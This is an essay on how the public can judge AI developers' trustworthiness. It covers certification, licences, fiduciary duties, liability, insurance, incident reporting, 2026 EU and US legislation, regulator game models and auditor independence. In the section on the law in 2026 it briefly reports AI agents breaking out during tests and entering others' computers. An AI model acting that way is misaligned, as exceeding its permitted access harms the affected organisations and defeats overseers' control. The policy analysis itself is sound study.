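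The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people need to be able to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, a view that Degli-Esposti and Arroyo take up in *Trustworthy humans and machines*. Governments often say they want the public to trust AI more, but O'Neill considers more trust the wrong aim, since Bernie Madoff's victims would have been better off trusting less. An advertising campaign that raised the share of people willing to trust AI from 46% to 60% without changing the systems would not help anyone tell which systems deserve trust. Developers should try to deserve trust and then give people evidence they can use to judge whether they do.

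Few people can evaluate a technical report, so they usually have to rely on someone else to judge the evidence. Hardin describes third-party certification as a way to secure good behaviour from people we need but would not otherwise trust. The third party may be a neighbour who recommends a plumber, a professional body that tests competence, or a guarantor. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of expert boards that accredit hospitals. They also point out that the public once distrusted X-rays and came to accept them after regulation, professional training and safety standards.

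AI systems that make predictions about people are harder to certify than X-ray machines. When a program estimates whether a student will graduate within four years, nobody can check the estimate at the time, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Dwork and Minow add that publishing the program would achieve little, since even experts can seldom interpret the features it has learned. An auditor can still learn a good deal by testing a system, for example by submitting the same loan application twice with only the postcode changed, or by comparing the scores of borrowers who later repaid.

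Certification also does little for people who are wrongly scored unless they can have the mistake corrected. Dwork and Minow want companies to spend more on correcting errors that could do more harm, and they note that a right of appeal is useless to someone who does not know that a program has scored her. They also mention an experiment in which people who could give feedback to an algorithmic system came to trust it less, perhaps because they saw more of its mistakes. By O'Neill's standard, that drop in trust could be a good result if the system deserved less trust than people had given it.

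### Does control replace trust?

If inspectors watched a developer so closely that it could not misbehave, the public would be safe. But they would have no more reason to trust the developer than the wife in Baier's example has to trust the husband she spies on. Hardin agrees that trust requires risk. According to Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum makes a similar point about computer security, which at best gives people safety and certainty rather than trust.

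Degli-Esposti and Arroyo also doubt that control is enough to protect the most vulnerable. A newborn baby cannot use information about the people who look after it, and a very sick patient may be little better off. Both depend on carers who want to find out what they need. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo therefore put more faith in professional norms that the people who build and run systems adopt as their own. Their argument covers what a dependent person needs, but not how she could find out whether a particular developer has adopted such norms.

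Control can weaken the motives it is meant to support. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports that late pick-ups roughly doubled after Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for them, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have felt obliged to be on time before the fine, and then to have treated it as the price of extra childcare. A developer that is occasionally fined for careless testing could likewise come to see carelessness as something it can pay for.

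However, some rules leave room for trust by limiting what is at stake. In many places a landlord has to place a tenant's deposit with a third party, so he can't just keep it. The tenant still depends on him to repair the boiler promptly, and he decides how to do it. Without enforceable contracts, people would have to keep their dealings small, as Hardin's example of the house sale showed. By Coleman's rule, if a law reduces someone's possible loss from nine times her possible gain to an amount equal to that gain, she needs to be only 50% sure of good treatment instead of 90%.

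This reply succeeds if the law prevents the worst outcomes and leaves ordinary decisions alone. The day-care fine did neither, because it was too small to prevent lateness and it replaced the parents' own sense of what they owed. A law that forbade developers to release a model that could help make biological weapons, but let them decide how it should write poetry, would still leave users many decisions to trust the developers with.

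### A duty of loyalty to users

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a more demanding duty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). People reveal a great deal about themselves to online companies and cannot see what the companies do with it, so they depend on the companies much as clients depend on their lawyers. Balkin concluded that the law should impose duties on the companies similar to those of lawyers, including confidentiality and loyalty. Schneier wants such duties for AI assistants too. A developer would break the duty if its chatbot steered someone with a draughty room towards an advertiser's heaters, even if its terms of service allowed this.

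Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of these companies already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes most of its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, loyalty to those users might require it to give up that income. A doctor may be tempted to recommend a profitable operation, but she can treat patients honestly and still earn a living. Khan and Pozen also feared that a weak duty of loyalty to users would make companies look more trustworthy than they were and distract legislators from stronger remedies such as competition law.

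Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have never permitted a company to break the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it before pursuing profit, as they do with pollution laws. This answers the legal objection better than the commercial one, because a company that relied on advertising would still profit from interpreting the duty as narrowly as the courts allowed. The duty seems more promising for AI services funded by subscriptions, because the company can be loyal to users without losing its income.

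A loan applicant is not the developer's user, so a duty to users would not protect her. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin suggested a separate duty to the general public, modelled on the law of nuisance. Just as a factory may not simply let its smoke drift over the neighbours' gardens, a company that uses algorithms should not shift the harm from its mistakes onto outsiders. This duty is weaker than loyalty, because it could oblige a developer to correct a careless score but not to put the applicant's interests ahead of the bank's.

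### Licences

A licence lets the authorities judge competence before anyone is harmed, and it gives its holder something to lose. The threat of losing it helps most where customers would not punish misconduct, since a regulator can withdraw a licence even if every customer is satisfied.

Licensing suits AI less well than medicine. A surgeon's skills change slowly, so an examination she passed last year is good evidence about her today. A developer may release several models a year, so a licence for the company would be weak evidence about its next model. Approving each model separately would provide better evidence but delay models that could do some good. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a month by improving diagnosis, three months of testing would lead to 3,000 avoidable deaths. The testing would be worthwhile only if it could be expected to prevent more harm than that.

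Licences can also protect the businesses that hold them from competition. A mandatory assessment costing $20 million would take 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer with sales of $40 billion, but 20% for a rival with sales of $100 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build.

### Lawsuits and insurance

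Liability gives a developer a financial reason to protect people who are not its customers. The correction to the bank's loan software, for example, would have cost $200,000 a year and saved the rejected applicants $300,000. If the developer had to compensate all of them, it would make the correction. But applicants often don't know that a score is wrong, and cannot easily prove it. Even if the bank contributed the $70,000 that the correction was worth to it, the developer would lose money on the correction unless it prevented at least $130,000 in successful claims, about 43% of the applicants' losses.

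Liability therefore deters obvious harms, such as a break-in by an AI agent, much better than mistakes that nobody notices. It also fails to deter a developer that could not pay for the damage. Governments could respond by requiring insurance. Like Coleman's guarantor, an insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to find out how careful the developer is. It might charge less to a company that tests its models thoroughly, or refuse to cover one that doesn't.

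Nuclear insurance is a possible model for covering AI disasters too large for one insurer. American law requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance, and to contribute to a common pool if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. The law also caps the total that operators have to pay, which weakens this incentive and leaves some of the risk with the public. AI insurers would also lack a long record of accidents from which to calculate premiums.

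### Reporting incidents

Confidential reporting would reveal mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone, which lawsuits cannot do. American pilots report errors to NASA partly because the aviation regulator treats prompt reports leniently. Leniency could also make AI developers much more willing to report. Suppose it reduced a developer's loss from disclosing an incident from 10 to 2, while the loss if someone else exposed it stayed at 30. The developer would then be better off reporting whenever the chance of exposure was above 1 in 15, rather than only when it was above 1 in 3.

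After an aviation accident, American law keeps the investigators' official report out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue using other evidence. A similar compromise could work for AI, where victims might object that leniency lets developers escape responsibility. The law would protect the report, but victims could still sue the company over what it did.

NASA also protects pilots by removing their names from reports, but this would work less well for AI. There are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so readers could often guess which company had sent a report. Reports from individual employees would help, since an engineer at a large company is harder to identify than the company itself. The scheme would also depend on someone noticing the incident. A pilot usually knows when he has flown too low, whereas a developer may take months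 to discover that an agent entered somebody else's computer.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator power over developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on transparency and risk, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their agents' break-ins. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, but the Commission had not announced any as of 6 December.

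The Act exempts research, and the agents broke out during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. Stanciuc also mentions that treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research might get round the exemption. The outcome matters because a model can be dangerous before release, as an aircraft can be on a test flight over a city, and a law that applied only after release would not cover that danger.

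Even a large maximum fine may deter less than it seems to. For a developer with sales of $40 billion, a fine of 3% of sales is $1.2 billion. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that investigators will discover a breach and impose the full fine, its expected loss is $120 million. The fine alone would not persuade it to adopt a safety measure that cost more than that.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress have made three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

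| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

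The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. As Hashim and colleagues note, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, which is a long time in AI. Its liability rule for unintended actions might help an organisation whose computers an agent had attacked, but it is less clear that the rule would cover a wrong credit score.

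The FRONTIER Act was a different kind of bill when it was introduced in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version would have set uniform national standards, partly to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. It included independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that varied by developer size.

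In the meantime, the government relies on a voluntary agreement. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and in January they are due to agree on standards for controlling their models. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that missed the deadline might be embarrassed but would not be penalized.

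Some developers have asked for stricter laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry turning regulation to its own advantage.

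Sacks has a point, because Anthropic could gain if the rules kept new competitors out or if the evaluators came to share its views. But a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the plan is good. A better test is whether each rule would still be worth having if Anthropic's rivals had proposed it. Outside testing easily passes this test. The waiting period is harder to judge, because it would slow the leading companies most but might also prolong their lead.

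### A game with a regulator

Laws have little effect unless somebody enforces them. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues model this problem as a game with three players. A user decides whether to trust and use an AI system, a developer decides whether to spend extra money on safety, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules or cut corners.

In one version, a safe system is worth 4 to the user, and the developer and regulator each receive 4 if she uses it. Making the system safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. If the regulator catches an unsafe developer, the developer loses 1.5 and the regulator loses another 0.5 by punishing it. The harm from unsafe AI can vary in the model. If it leaves the user 1 worse off than not using AI, the payoffs when she uses the system are as follows.

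| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Cuts corners | −1 | 4 | 4 |

If she does not use it, nobody earns anything, but the developer and the regulator still bear the basic costs of safety and enforcement.

In the model, the regulator does better by cutting corners whatever the others do. The developer then faces no punishment and saves money by skipping safety measures, and users stay away. A harsher penalty makes no difference, because nobody imposes it. The players reach this outcome by copying whichever strategies are doing well, rather than by working it out in advance.

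Alalawi and colleagues found that rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers could leave safety and enforcement rising and falling indefinitely. Suppose the reward is 2, and people keep using AI because even unsafe systems do them some good. Regulators then do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. But once most developers are safe, regulators have few offenders to catch and stop looking. Developers then start to neglect safety, which makes enforcement worthwhile again.

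They obtained better results when users could see each regulator's record and used AI only if its regulator did a good job. A regulator that cuts corners then loses its income of 4, because that income depends on people using AI. The payoffs imply that safe development, enforcement and trust can sustain one another if two conditions hold:

1. The penalty for an unsafe developer is greater than the cost of safety (here 1.5 against 0.5).
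2. The regulator's income from doing its job well is greater than the cost of enforcement (here 4 against 0.5).

If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the second condition fails and the good outcome is lost. Enforcement could easily become that expensive with advanced AI, since regulators need costly computers and compete with developers for expert staff. Even when the conditions hold, a society may not reach the good outcome. If nobody uses AI at the start, regulators earn nothing by enforcing the rules.

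In the model, a regulator's funding depends on people using AI, which is truer of a private certifier than of a government agency with a fixed budget. Users in the model can also avoid badly regulated AI, a choice that many affected people lack. A loan applicant cannot avoid badly regulated software if she doesn't know which software the bank uses. Banks, hospitals and journalists would have to judge how well the software is regulated for people like her, and a bank has less reason than she does to mind if the software is unfair to her.

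A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), studies how much checking users should do themselves. It defines trust as checking less often. One type of user in its model checks a developer every time until it has behaved well three times in a row, then checks a quarter of the time. If the user catches the developer misbehaving, they go back to checking every time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this user does less than half as much checking, on average, as one who checks every time.

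In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe AI was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When checking cost users little, developers still became safe, because enough users would notice misconduct and leave. At a higher cost of checking, safety rose and fell in cycles. When the cost was higher still, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and people eventually gave up using the systems. Bashir and colleagues conclude that for safe AI to be widely used, penalties must exceed the cost of safety, and checking must cost little enough for users to do it at least occasionally, much as a patient might sometimes ask for a second opinion.

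### Who checks the checkers?

A person who trusts an AI system because an auditor approved it has to trust the auditor. If she needs a second auditor to vouch for the first, she will need a third to vouch for the second, and so on without end. Dwork and Minow warn that outside review will not create trust if people distrust the reviewers, and falling confidence in America's health agencies shows that even well-established reviewers can lose the public's trust.

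Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may lose the contract for being too strict. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study of industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

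An honest auditor also needs enough access. If she can only query a released model as a customer would, she will learn nothing about a stronger model that the company uses internally. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside the company, where they could test that model before anyone used it. But evaluators who work there every day depend on the staff for information, and some may hope the company will hire them later. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for their knowledge of the 737 MAX and lost some of its independence as a result. A government could rotate evaluators between companies and make them wait before taking a job at one, though it might then struggle to recruit them.

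Auditors can be checked without an endless chain of checkers, because checking an audit can take much less work than doing one. Suppose an auditor could earn $50,000 in repeat business by writing a lenient report, but would lose a licence worth $1 million if she were caught. If a public body repeated one audit in ten and always detected leniency in those it repeated, her expected loss would be $100,000, twice what she could gain. The body could therefore deter her with a tenth of the work of repeating every audit. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that evaluators should also register their planned tests in advance, which would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing result.

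Somebody still has to watch the public body. Courts can review its decisions, legislators can question its officials and journalists can investigate them. They also check one another, so oversight can work without anyone having the last word. This gives people some protection as long as the watchers have different interests. If the auditors, the officials and the experts who advise the legislators all came from the same few AI companies and expected to return to them, they could all miss the same problem.
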